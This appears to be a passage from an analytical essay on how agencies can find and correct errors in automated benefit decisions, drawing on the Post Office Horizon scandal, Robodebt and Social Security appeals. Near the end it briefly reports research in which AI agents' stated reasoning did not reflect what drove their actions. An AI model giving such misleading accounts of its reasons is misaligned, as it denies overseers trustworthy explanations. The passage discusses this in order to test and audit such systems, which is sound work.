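| Investigation, 20% report, no faults traced | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Investigation, 2% report, a fifth of the rest traced | 4,240 | 0 | 4,240 |
| Investigation, 2% report, no faults traced | 300 | 0 | 300 |

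With the original assumptions, a hundred hours spent on reports correct 30 errors, a hundred hours spent on tracing faults correct 17, and a hundred hours of prior review achieve a net gain of six. But investigation does much worse than prior review if hardly anyone reports an error and staff find no common fault, which is a realistic danger. Marcus and colleagues cite a 1965 study of several hundred people refused welfare, of whom only two knew enough about the hearing process to use it. If staff trace no faults at all, more than about 12 per cent of wrongly refused people have to report the error for investigation to do better. The fourth row may also be too optimistic, because staff have fewer clues to the faults when there are few reports.

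For prior review to match the 6,400, reviewers would need a hit rate of about 40 per cent without raising more false alarms. They could not achieve this by overriding more readily, because with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2), a hit rate of 40 per cent would mean overriding about 12,000 correct decisions to fix 8,000 wrong ones. They would need a d′ of about 2.7. With a d′ of 3, prior review would have a net gain of about 9,000 and would beat investigation. An agency that has measured its reviewers' sensitivity and found it this high should keep them on prior review.

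The comparison also treats a correction in June as equal to one in March, although investigation corrects errors only after the harm has begun. With the original assumptions, investigation still prevents more harm if a late correction undoes at least 29 per cent of the harm that an early one would have prevented. Paying arrears for a small underpayment easily undoes that much, but when the harm is irreversible, a late correction may undo almost none of it.

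### Investigators make mistakes too

Investigators are unlikely to settle every report correctly. They are often the same people who used to approve the decisions, and they may defer to the software as they did before.

Suppose an investigator is no better than the reviewer at telling wrong decisions from correct ones, with a d′ of 2. She still benefits, as anyone who hears challenges does, because a higher share of the decisions she sees are wrong, here 60 per cent. If she too wants to make as few mistakes as possible, her best criterion is about −0.2, so she overturns a refusal unless it looks fairly sound. Her hit rate is then about 89 per cent and her false-alarm rate about 21 per cent.

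She and her colleagues would reverse about 2,660 of the 3,000 wrong refusals and about 425 of the 2,000 correct ones. The net gain of roughly 2,230 is still larger than with prior review, and it takes a third of the hours. A false-alarm rate of 21 per cent would be disastrous if reviewers checked every decision, but here it applies to only 2,000 of them.

The assumption of equal skill probably underestimates investigators. They have two hours, compared with a reviewer's 108 seconds, and they can ask the claimant and the employer what happened. But time and a full file don't guarantee that errors are caught, as Ho and colleagues found at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Investigators whose manager chose the software could also face similar pressure to find few errors.

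Misunderstanding a fault is more dangerous than misjudging a single case. A reviewer who misreads a file harms one person, but an investigator who misunderstands a fault can have hundreds of correct decisions changed. If she also adjusts the rule, the error will continue in every new case. That is why the team in the example decided 50 claims from scratch before touching the other 850, and why the programmer tested the new version on claims that had already been decided correctly.

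### Error data at the Social Security Appeals Council

The US Social Security Administration has looked for recurring causes of error on a large scale, although judges, not software, made the decisions. A person who is refused disability benefits can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the result, and finally go to a federal court. The Council may let the judge's decision stand, replace it or send the case back to the judge.

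In 1987 ACUS urged the Council to abandon its "exclusive focus on processing the stream of individual cases". Drawing on a study by Koch and Koplow (1987), it recommended that the Council review far fewer cases and use the time to study recurring problems, guide judges and advise policymakers. ACUS added that the government should seriously consider abolishing the Council if this brought no improvement within some years.

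The agency did not act on the advice at first. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that in 1995 the agency sent some of the Council's analysts to help with a backlog of hearings, which helped create a new backlog at the Council. Any agency with a team of investigators will be tempted to reassign them in the same way, because unprocessed cases are visible every week, unlike untraced faults.

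Council members knew from experience that the most common reasons for remands hardly changed from year to year. Sending cases back corrected those cases but didn't teach anyone to avoid the errors. The members had no data to prove this, however. In the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Gerald Ray, Social Security Administration*, Ray recalls that when he joined the agency, it had figures on the numbers and types of cases but little on performance.

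In March 2008 the Council began to record errors in a standard form. Its members had set out the rules for disability claims as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. Reviewers have a set of more than 500 questions and answer the ones that apply to the case. Their answers show at which step the judge went wrong. By 2012 the Council had identified 170 types of error and could count how often and where each occurred.

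The pattern of an error suggests its cause. If one judge keeps making the same mistake, she probably misunderstands the rule, and the Council can send her a short training module on it. If nearly all judges make it, the policy itself is probably unclear and needs rewriting. Similarly, software errors that cluster around one employer suggest bad data from that employer, while errors spread evenly across employers suggest a bad rule.

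When something in the data looks odd, a board of senior officials can order a "focused review". A team of lawyers reads a sample of 60 or more cases, studies a smaller number in depth and agrees on its findings. It then reports to executives, who decide what to do. The Council does not change the decisions in the sample, even those it finds wrong, but it may refer a case elsewhere if it suspects fraud. This spares people whom the agency has paid by mistake. But if an agency handled wrongful refusals this way, it would fix the fault without paying the people it had wrongly refused.

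The Council also reviews decisions that nobody appealed. Since fiscal year 2011, a separate division has drawn between 3,500 and 7,100 of these a year at random, most of them awards. This is close to what Mashaw recommended, and it finds errors that claimants have no reason to report.

An earlier programme shows how an agency can bias such a search. In 1980 Congress, worried about the rising share of claims that judges allowed, ordered the agency to review more of their decisions. The agency began with the judges who granted benefits most often. An association of judges sued, arguing that this violated their independence, though by then the agency had stopped choosing judges by their allowance rates. An agency reviewing software could introduce a similar bias by tracing only the faults that cost it money, although software has no independence to protect.

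Ray and Lubbers describe the results of the Council's work as dramatic. Their figures for fiscal years 2010 to 2014 include the following:

| Measure | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of closed requests in which the Council granted review | 24.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| Share of closed requests that the Council sent back to a judge | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Share of appealable Council decisions that went to court | 16.2% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
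| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

The agency's inspector general also reported fewer quality problems in decisions by judges who decided many cases and allowed a high share of them. He found problems in 66 per cent of their decisions from 2010 and 28 per cent of those from 2013. After the Council replaced lectures with work on real cases, its new employees became proficient in about five months instead of eighteen.

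These figures are encouraging but do not prove that the error data caused the improvement. There was no control group, and in the same years the agency watched unusual judges more closely and gave some of them fewer cases. Ray played a central part in the programme, and Lubbers was once research director of ACUS, whose advice the article credits. The first two rows of the table also measure the Council's behaviour. It may have sent back fewer cases because judges made fewer errors, or because its staff checked less carefully. Each employee closed about 100 requests in 2011 and 146 in 2013, so staff had less time for each request.

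Court remands are a better test because the courts do not answer to the agency. They fell for three years and then rose almost to their 2010 level. A single year's figure may mislead, since it compares remands with the cases filed that year, and many remands concern cases from earlier years. Still, the court figures show much less lasting progress than the Council's own measure.

The Council's workload also casts doubt on the assumption that a report takes two hours. At 146 requests a year, each request takes about twelve hours of working time. That figure includes support staff and other duties, and disability files are long and full of medical evidence, so a dispute about one month's wages should take less. But if a report took twelve hours, the 30,000 hours in the comparison would cover only 2,500 reports. Staff would correct 1,500 refusals, have no time left to trace faults, and achieve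 less than prior review. If staff traced no faults, investigating reports would match prior review at just under ten hours a report.

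## The powers an investigating team needs

The investigator who traced the payment-date fault saved wage data, phoned an employer, searched past refusals and got a programmer to change a rule. In most organisations she would need permission for nearly every step, often from the people with the most to lose from what she finds. The table lists the powers she used and two more she would need if her agency resisted: halting the system and publishing the findings.

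| Power | What happens without it | Who usually holds it | Why they resist sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a decision | She recommends payment, and the claimant stays unpaid | The office that made the decision | Every reversal counts against its accuracy |
| Suspend its effects meanwhile | The family loses its home before the answer comes | Payments and debt-recovery staff | Some of the money never comes back |
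| Obtain data and staff time | She cannot test her explanation | IT, legal and finance departments | The files may expose their own mistakes |
| Reopen similar cases | One person gets her money and about 719 do not | The head of the programme | The bill, and the admission of liability |
| Order or veto a change | The fault causes new errors every month | The owner of the software or rule | A hasty repair may break something else |
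| Halt the system | Errors pile up while people argue about the repair | The chief executive or minister | Lost savings and public embarrassment |
| Publish findings | Managers can shelve the report | Lawyers and the press office | Headlines and lawsuits |

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to British post offices, and for most of the time it ran, nobody used these powers on behalf of the people it harmed. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. When they had less, the Post Office expected them to make up the difference. Many phoned its helpline to say the figure made no sense. The Post Office treated these error reports as evidence that money was missing.

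The Post Office had a legitimate reason to look into missing cash, because some people who handle other people's money steal it. But its investigators were looking for a thief, and their main evidence was Horizon's own figures. In England and Wales it could also prosecute without going through the police. A sub-postmaster who disputed a shortfall became a suspect, and one who hid it by knowingly signing incorrect accounts risked a charge of false accounting.

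*Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) summarises the first volume of the public inquiry's final report. Courts across the UK wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. That is around sixty a year across thousands of branches, so an investigator could easily mistake each case for an isolated theft. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the Horizon software could be wrong. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

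In 2012, after pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. The firm identified defects in the software, but it depended on the Post Office for documents. The Post Office withheld prosecution files the investigators wanted, and in 2015 it dismissed them. They had no power to demand a file, stop a prosecution or prevent their own dismissal. Confidentiality was still an issue years later. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Reports and statements* lists a June 2022 statement by the chair on the Post Office, non-disclosure agreements and Second Sight.

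The sub-postmasters won in the High Court in 2019, about 19 years after the false prosecutions began, according to the timeline in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a journalist's blog post. The court could order the Post Office to hand over documents, which Second Sight could not do. But to get that order, the people who had reported the errors had to find the money for a lawsuit.

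### Rulings that nobody had to follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years despite many complaints, staff warnings and legal rulings. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits had declared with annual figures from the tax office, and often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. But entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. A woman who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then lived on benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The department could demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

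The department had good evidence of the fault before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the Royal Commission's findings on the scheme, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of the debts that staff calculated by averaging differed from those they calculated by hand. In the same year, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, received legal advice that such debts might not comply with the law.

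By early 2017 complaints were straining the department's system for handling them. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to her supervisor, a help desk and her director. She then wrote to the head of the department, who in the Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns. The government used the media to attack its critics and singled out recipients who had complained. The responsible minister ordered some repairs, including a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but the averaging formula stayed in place.

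People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had the power to reverse a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister's statement, gives 424 instead of 431. Either way, about four in five of these rulings went against the department, though people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

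In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that the averaging method itself was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. The department did not appeal. It accepted each ruling for the person concerned and kept using averaging for everyone else. First-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, and an appeal to the second tier would have made them public, so the department avoided publicity by not appealing.

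The head of the department's appeals branch had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, although her staff had other work. One person could have picked out the rulings that rejected the method, not just the amount, but this would have helped only if somebody above her had been required to respond.

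Lawyers and watchdogs had no more effect. In August 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was impermissible, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The Commission also found that the two departments had acted to deceive the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in part by not disclosing the 2014 legal advice. In the opinion piece *Silencing the evidence*, Nigel Carney writes that the Commission found the Ombudsman knew it had received misleading information but did not use its power to compel evidence. An investigator who has to work with the same officials next year may be reluctant to use such a power.

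The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, publication of those rulings, and a body to audit automated decisions. These would make it much harder for officials to claim they did not know about a problem. But none would give an outside body the power to stop a scheme, so officials who have read a ruling could still ignore it.

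### Staff, files and old cases

Whoever sets an investigation's budget can slow it without refusing any requests. Operation Olympos, the police investigation into the Post Office scandal, has 111 investigators and eight million documents. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the operation needs 210 investigators to send its files to prosecutors by early 2028, and that without them it could take up to five years longer. The police projected a budget of up to £19.3m for 2026/27, and the government had allocated £2.8m towards it. The taxpayer-funded Post Office had paid one law firm £86m to represent it at the public inquiry.

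An agency could reserve a fixed share of staff hours each year for investigations. This would keep managers from reassigning investigators whenever a backlog grows, as managers did at the Social Security Appeals Council.

Reopening similar cases is usually the most expensive power. The UK government has paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October 2026 the government announced independent reviews for people who had accepted a fixed sum they now consider too low, and for people who were refused one for lack of evidence. It also announced an investigation into software that post offices used before Horizon. The inquiry's first volume had criticised the Post Office and its advisers for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation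 offers, and an organisation that decides how much to pay the people it has harmed has an obvious incentive to pay little.

Errors at one organisation can also affect decisions at another. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud. A Post Office investigator has no authority to reopen the department's cases, but she could have a duty to warn every organisation that relied on the same data.

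The team could have the power to order staff to decide the affected cases again. Ministers would find the money or explain in public why they will not, because few people would want a team of caseworkers to commit a government to spending £1.7 billion.

### Suspending a debt and stopping a system

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency stop recovering a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows recovery. Finance departments can object that people will dispute valid debts to gain time. Suppose 5,000 people dispute debts of $2,000 each, 3,000 of them correctly, and the pause makes 5 per cent of the valid debts uncollectable. The agency would lose $200,000, and 3,000 people would not have to pay money they never owed.

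If the pause attracts another 6,000 unfounded disputes, the loss rises to $800,000. Investigating them at two hours each would also take 12,000 hours and delay answers for people with valid disputes. An agency could limit this by pausing recovery automatically for 60 days and extending the pause only if an investigator finds the dispute plausible.

The power to halt a whole system is harder to delegate. Executives and ministers tend to keep it because a halt costs money immediately and shows the public that something is wrong. The savings from Robodebt were part of the government's budget, and the Commission found that the focus on savings meant stopping the scheme was never an option.

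Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull an "andon cord" on seeing a fault, and the line stops if the team cannot fix the problem quickly. Amazon gave its customer-service staff a version of this power. As its executives have described it, an agent who hears repeated complaints about a product can take it off sale until somebody fixes the cause. The agent does not have to prove the cause or persuade the people whose sales depend on the product.

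Giving staff the power to halt a process is easier for a shop than for a benefits agency. Returned goods cost Amazon money, so it shares the customer's interest in finding the defect, while an agency may save money by wrongly refusing a claim. A mistaken halt also costs Amazon only a few days' sales of one product, whereas stopping all of an agency's payments could do more harm than the fault. The agency's staff would need the power to stop only the harmful step, such as one type of debt notice, while benefits continue.

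The number of complaints that triggers a halt also affects how often halts happen by chance. Suppose an agency sorts complaints into 200 kinds and receives an average of one of each kind per week. If five of the same kind in a week trigger a halt, chance alone will cause about three halts a month. With a threshold of seven, it will cause about one a year. These figures assume that complaints arrive independently. A newspaper article or a rumour could prompt many at once, so an investigator should check each halt within hours and be able to lift it.

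### Separating causes from blame

The Post Office's investigators were trying to find out who was to blame for a shortfall, which gave them little reason to ask whether it existed. Aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for causes, while another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules and punishes violations. The Board can therefore find that a bad rule contributed to a crash without criticising its own work.

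Pilots can also report mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A benefits agency could similarly promise not to discipline a caseworker who reports approving a wrong decision, unless she acted dishonestly. It could also promise claimants that a complaint will not by itself start a fraud inquiry. If evidence of fraud appears, a separate team can investigate it. At the Post Office, such a rule would have required someone to establish that money was really missing before anyone asked who took it.

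The Safety Board cannot order changes. It publishes recommendations, and the transport department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. This leaves technical decisions to people who know the consequences, and makes it embarrassing for them to do nothing. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a public dashboard of that inquiry's recommendations. But embarrassment puts more pressure on an airline, which can lose passengers, than on an agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere. So an agency's investigators probably also need a veto over new versions of the software, with a senior official from outside the programme to settle disputes.

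An investigating team needs both inside knowledge and independence. The people who know an aircraft best often work for its manufacturer or the airline. The Safety Board lets these companies lend technical staff to help establish the facts, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. Outsiders also wrote the conclusions about the Post Office, but the Post Office controlled their access to the facts. An agency could staff its team with its own caseworkers and programmers, and have an outside board appoint and dismiss the team's head and release the team's reports.

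Findings about people take longer than findings about software because the people criticised must have a fair hearing. Williams (2026) explains in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the law requires him to warn those he is likely to criticise and consider their replies. The Post Office inquiry's hearings ended in December 2024. By July 2026 he had sent warning letters for two of the remaining five volumes, and the report was still some months from completion. According to the Post Office Scandal blog, police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges.

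The people Williams may criticise should have the fair hearing that many sub-postmasters never got. But he published the volume on victims and compensation a year earlier because it did not depend on the rest of the report. An investigating team can likewise publish the fault and its remedy first and leave criticism of individuals to a slower process.

Australia's experience supports this division. Its anti-corruption commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The anti-corruption commission heard 39 witnesses in private, partly to avoid prejudicing possible prosecutions, according to *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia that objects to the private hearings. The Royal Commission had blamed the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet for not questioning contradictory advice. The anti-corruption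 commission found that he was not corrupt and blamed the departments for his failure to notice misleading advice, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. How much each person was to blame remained in dispute for years, but one tribunal member could establish in one case that averaging was wrong.

### Investigations that change nothing

A team with all seven powers can still become a second layer of approval if it closes reports without finding out whether the decisions were wrong. Targets for closed cases encourage this because confirming a decision is usually quicker than overturning it.

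Suppose an investigator works 35 hours a week and has to close 30 reports. Sending a letter to confirm a decision takes her 15 minutes and overturning one takes three hours, so she has time to overturn at most ten. If 18 of the 30 decisions were wrong, at least eight wrong decisions will stand, however skilled she is. With a target of 18 reports and the same error rate, she could correct the eleven or so wrong decisions but would have no time to trace a systematic fault. Nobody with a weekly target will start a search that takes a thousand hours, because it counts as only one closed report.

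Managers could set aside hours for tracing faults and count how often the same error returns after a repair. They could also have an outsider reinvestigate a random sample of closed reports. These measures all need a standard of correctness independent of the system under investigation. Australia's Department of Human Services reported that about 80 per cent of the Robodebt letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Some of those debts were probably errors, because the department had calculated many of them by averaging. Critics who put the error rate at 20 per cent counted only the letters that had not ended in a debt.

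The staff also have to learn a different job. People who have approved decisions for years know the rules and the common problems in the files, but they are used to asking whether a decision is defensible. An investigator has to ask what else could explain the evidence, interview people who may be angry or frightened, and search the data for cases that would prove her wrong. Some reported errors may involve decisions she approved herself, and her manager should give those to a colleague.

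When Robodebt's online system failed, the department brought in many short-term contract and labour-hire workers to handle enquiries. These workers can explain a decision to a caller but are unlikely to know enough to doubt it. New staff at the Appeals Council needed about five months to become proficient, so an agency that moves all its approvers to investigation at once should expect a backlog for the first six months. If it moves them in small groups, the first group can train the next.

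## The records and tools that make a decision traceable

The investigator could trace the payment-date fault only because the agency had kept a full decision record. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step between them, such as which rule somebody applied to which material. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, reproduce it and challenge it.

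### The record of one refusal

The table lists what the record of the woman's refused March claim should contain, and what the investigator could not do without each part. A prompt is the text of the instructions an agency gives a language model.

| Part of the record | In the refused claim | What the investigator cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | $2,400 paid on 3 March for work in February | Replay the decision after a later wage filing has replaced the figures |
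| Source of each input | The employer's filing, matched by social security number | Tell an employer's mistake from a mix-up between two people |
| Versions of rules, model and prompt | Version 14 of the earnings rule, no language model | Know whether she is testing the software that refused the claim |
| Intermediate outputs | "Earnings in March: $2,400" | See at which step February's wages became March's |
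| Thresholds | No benefit above $900 a month | Tell whether a smaller error would have mattered |
| What a reviewer saw and did | Nobody reviewed the claim | Judge whether a reviewer could have noticed the error |
| The notice | Its text, address and date | Tell whether the woman knew in time to object |

Programmers tend to store only the data that their software uses, which can hide a fault. Suppose the agency had stored the amount and the payment date but not the period of work, because no rule used it. The investigator could replay the refusal exactly and see nothing wrong in the record. She could still phone the employer and correct this one claim, but she could not find the other people affected, because that would require comparing each payment date with the period of work.

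If the agency had refused 20,000 claims because of earnings, phoning every employer for 15 minutes would take 5,000 hours, a sixth of its total time for checking. Phoning the employers of 400 people chosen at random would take only 100 hours. If 18 of the 400 had the same problem, she could estimate that the fault had affected between about 600 and 1,400 people, but she still wouldn't know who most of them were. The agency could have avoided this by storing each employer's filing as it arrived.

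If a person took part in the decision, the record also needs to include that person's reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw the same risk score treated defendants differently by race. The state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form others could assess. The pattern emerged only in a later statistical study, which could not show why any one judge had departed from the score.

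Staff should record their reasons when they decide, because after a complaint they can usually find some reason for almost any decision. As Brandes explains, American courts judge an agency by the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones.

### From one refusal to all the others

With a complete record, an investigator can follow the same procedure for any reported error:

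1. Load the record of the decision and the version of the software that made it.
2. Replay the decision by running that version on the stored inputs. If the outcome differs from the original, find out why before going on.
3. List the inputs that could explain the complaint, and ask the claimant, the employer or another source what each value should have been.
4. Replace one input at a time, run the software again and note which replacement changes the outcome.
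5. Search all past decisions for those that share this cause.
6. Draw a random sample of them, decide them again from scratch and estimate how many people the fault affected.
7. After the repair, rerun all the decisions from the search, together with old decisions that were correct. Have a person examine every outcome that changes.

A different outcome in step 2 may mean that an officer changed the decision by hand, that the agency stored the data after an update, or that the software uses randomness.

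The investigator needs evidence for each replacement she makes in step 4. Setting earnings to zero would reverse any refusal based on earnings, whether or not the refusal was right. If a true input led to a wrong outcome, as the woman's payment date did, the rule is probably at fault. If the input was false, the fault is in the data, and the search in step 5 should cover everyone whose data came from the same source.

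Replaying a decision shows what the software did, but the investigator has to apply the written rule herself to find out what it should have done. Brandes constructed a record in which a system had misapplied a rule about changes to clinical trials. The rule covered only changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, and this change came earlier. The record was truthful and complete, so it passed every automated check of its format. Rerunning the system would have repeated the mistake, but a reader who compared the date of the change with the date enrollment began would have found it.

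### Where the procedure breaks down

An agency cannot replay an old decision if it has overwritten the data the decision used. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a program which reads a rapidly changing database may behave differently each time it runs. The agency could save the program's entire environment for every decision, but they call this unwieldy. It is simpler to keep each old value in the database with the dates between which it applied, so that an investigator can look up what the wage record contained on the day of the refusal. If a model learns from every case, the agency also has to save a copy of the model at each update, because the model itself will have changed since the decision.

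The software may also belong to a company that keeps its workings secret. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an applicant in Australia who could not find out how a system had calculated rent subsidies, because an outside supplier owned it and it was protected as intellectual property. The paper recommends that organisations settle their right to audit a supplier, or to demand information from it, when they buy a system.

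A supplier could keep its code secret and still let investigators run old versions on inputs of their choice. Kroll and colleagues consider such black-box testing the least powerful way to understand software, since it may show that an output changes without showing why. But it would have been enough to discover that the payment date mattered and to find the people affected. The supplier would then have to find and fix the faulty line of code. The contract would have to require the supplier to keep old versions running for as long as people can appeal.

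Changing one input at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose the software refuses anyone with a fraud score of 50 or more. A claimant should have scored 25, but her file contains an outdated address and another person's debt, each of which adds 30 points, so she scores 85. Correcting either error alone leaves her at 55, and she is still refused, so an investigator who tests them separately will conclude that neither caused the refusal.

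If each error had added only 15 points, the claimant would have scored 55, and correcting either one would have reversed the refusal. The investigator might then blame the address alone and search for everyone with an outdated address, even though most of them had never been harmed by it. She can avoid both mistakes by correcting all the errors together and then putting them back one at a time. She would find that either error alone causes a refusal in the first case, while the second requires both.

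Software can test many combinations of inputs quickly, but finding out the true value of each input takes far longer. For example, forty inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, which a computer may test in minutes.

Language models add another difficulty because they may answer the same question differently on each run. Suppose an agency uses one to read letters and judge whether people had a good reason for leaving their jobs. The model refused a claim, but it recommends payment when an investigator replays the case. The refusal may still have been correct and the record may still be complete, so she has to compare how often the model refuses before and after a correction. If it refuses in 35 of 50 runs with the stored letter and in 5 of 50 after she corrects a misread date, the date clearly matters. If the correction lowers the refusal rate only from 40 to 30 per cent, she needs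 about 350 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A model that refuses the same claim in 35 of 50 runs is a problem because another person with an identical letter might have been paid. The variation also lets the agency cheat. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone can rerun a program with random elements until it produces the result they want. An investigator could do the same without meaning to, so she should set the number of runs beforehand and keep all the results.

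Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice come with a condition that would have reversed it, so that a third party can test it. If the model writes that it refused the claim because the woman never complained to her employer about unsafe machinery, the investigator can add such a complaint to a copy of the letter. If the model refuses just as often, the stated reason did not drive the refusal. If it refuses less often, the reason played some part, though others may have mattered more. Lumbroso's examples mostly describe the author's own work with AI models and do not test how well the method works.

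### Proof that everyone got the same rule

People who distrust an agency may suspect that it changed the rule after they complained, or never applied it to them. Publishing the source code would not settle this, because nobody can tell from the code whether the agency used it in a particular case. Kroll and colleagues note that even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. If the system learned its rule from past cases, the code shows how it learned but not the rule. Publishing a fraud rule may also help people evade it.

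"Accountable Algorithms" proposes that agencies be able to prove procedural regularity, which means that an agency applied the same rules to everyone and fixed them before knowing whom they would affect. Each decision must also be reproducible from the rules and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random choices.

One tool for this is a cryptographic commitment, which lets the agency show later that it hasn't changed its rule. Before deciding any claims, the agency uses a mathematical function to turn the file containing the rule into a short code, which it publishes. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. If a dispute arises, the agency gives the file to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match, since changing even one character in the file would produce a different code. A more advanced tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the agency prove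 that it followed the rule without revealing the rule. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, an abstract for a talk, describes audit logs that combine the two tools so that the public can verify that all decisions followed the same policy.

These tools would not have stopped Robodebt, which applied the same unlawful averaging method to everyone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. They also discuss ways to build protection against discrimination into software. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code.

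A commitment also cannot show that a record was true when the agency sealed it. Brandes altered a record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and it still passed every automated check. An investigator could expose such a change only by comparing the record with one that the decision-maker did not write. In a benefits case about wages, this could be the employer's payroll or the claimant's bank statement, either of which may be more useful than a sealed log.

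### Records of how the system came about

The record of the woman's refusal shows that the software used the payment date, but not why it did. Perhaps a programmer misread the law, or a manager knew about the problem and accepted it because employers report payment dates more reliably. Any record of the reason would be in design documents and old e-mails.

Cobbe and colleagues call a process reviewable if its owners keep the records that others need to assess it from beginning to end. They divide the process into four stages:

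| Stage | Useful records | Question about the payment date |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aims, risk assessments, contracts | Did anyone tell the supplier that the date of work counts? |
| Model building | Choice of data, rejected options, test results | Did the tests include wages that arrived a month late? |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, staff actions, consequences | Which people did the software refuse for this reason? |
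| Investigation | Audits, findings, repairs, disclosures | Had an earlier audit found the fault? |

The idea comes from English administrative law, where judges usually ask whether a public body made its decision properly, not whether they would have made the same one. An official must consider all relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. A judge can apply this test to software without understanding its mathematics, for instance by finding that the software ignored the period of work.

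Many organisations have manuals and specifications, but Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the plan. For example, a manual may require reviewers to open the wage file, while the system's log shows that they opened it in one case out of ten.

Cobbe and colleagues' framework covers faults that a commitment to a fixed rule would not address, but it is harder to verify. An auditor can check in seconds whether two codes match, but needs time and expertise to judge whether an agency considered the right risks. Cobbe and colleagues also do not specify a format for the records and did not test the framework on a working system. An agency could use commitments to protect its files from later changes and the framework to decide which files to keep.

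### Logging and explanations under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them to log events automatically. The logs have to help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. An investigator could not replay a benefits refusal from a log of only times, software versions and error messages, though an agency might argue that such a log is enough.

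Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. These duties apply to public benefits from December 2027.

Six months is short compared with the time it can take to discover a fault. The tribunal ruling that Robodebt's averaging method itself was unlawful came 20 months after the scheme began. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would by then have lost those from the first 14 months. Agencies should therefore keep logs of benefit decisions for at least as long as people have to appeal, plus the time an investigation takes.

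Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and they believe the decision significantly harms them. The organisation has to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the woman, one sentence saying that the software had found earnings of $2,400 in March might be enough, because she knows when she worked. But the article does not entitle her to the decision record or a replay. Someone refused because of another person's debt may not recognise the error from a general reference to "financial risk".

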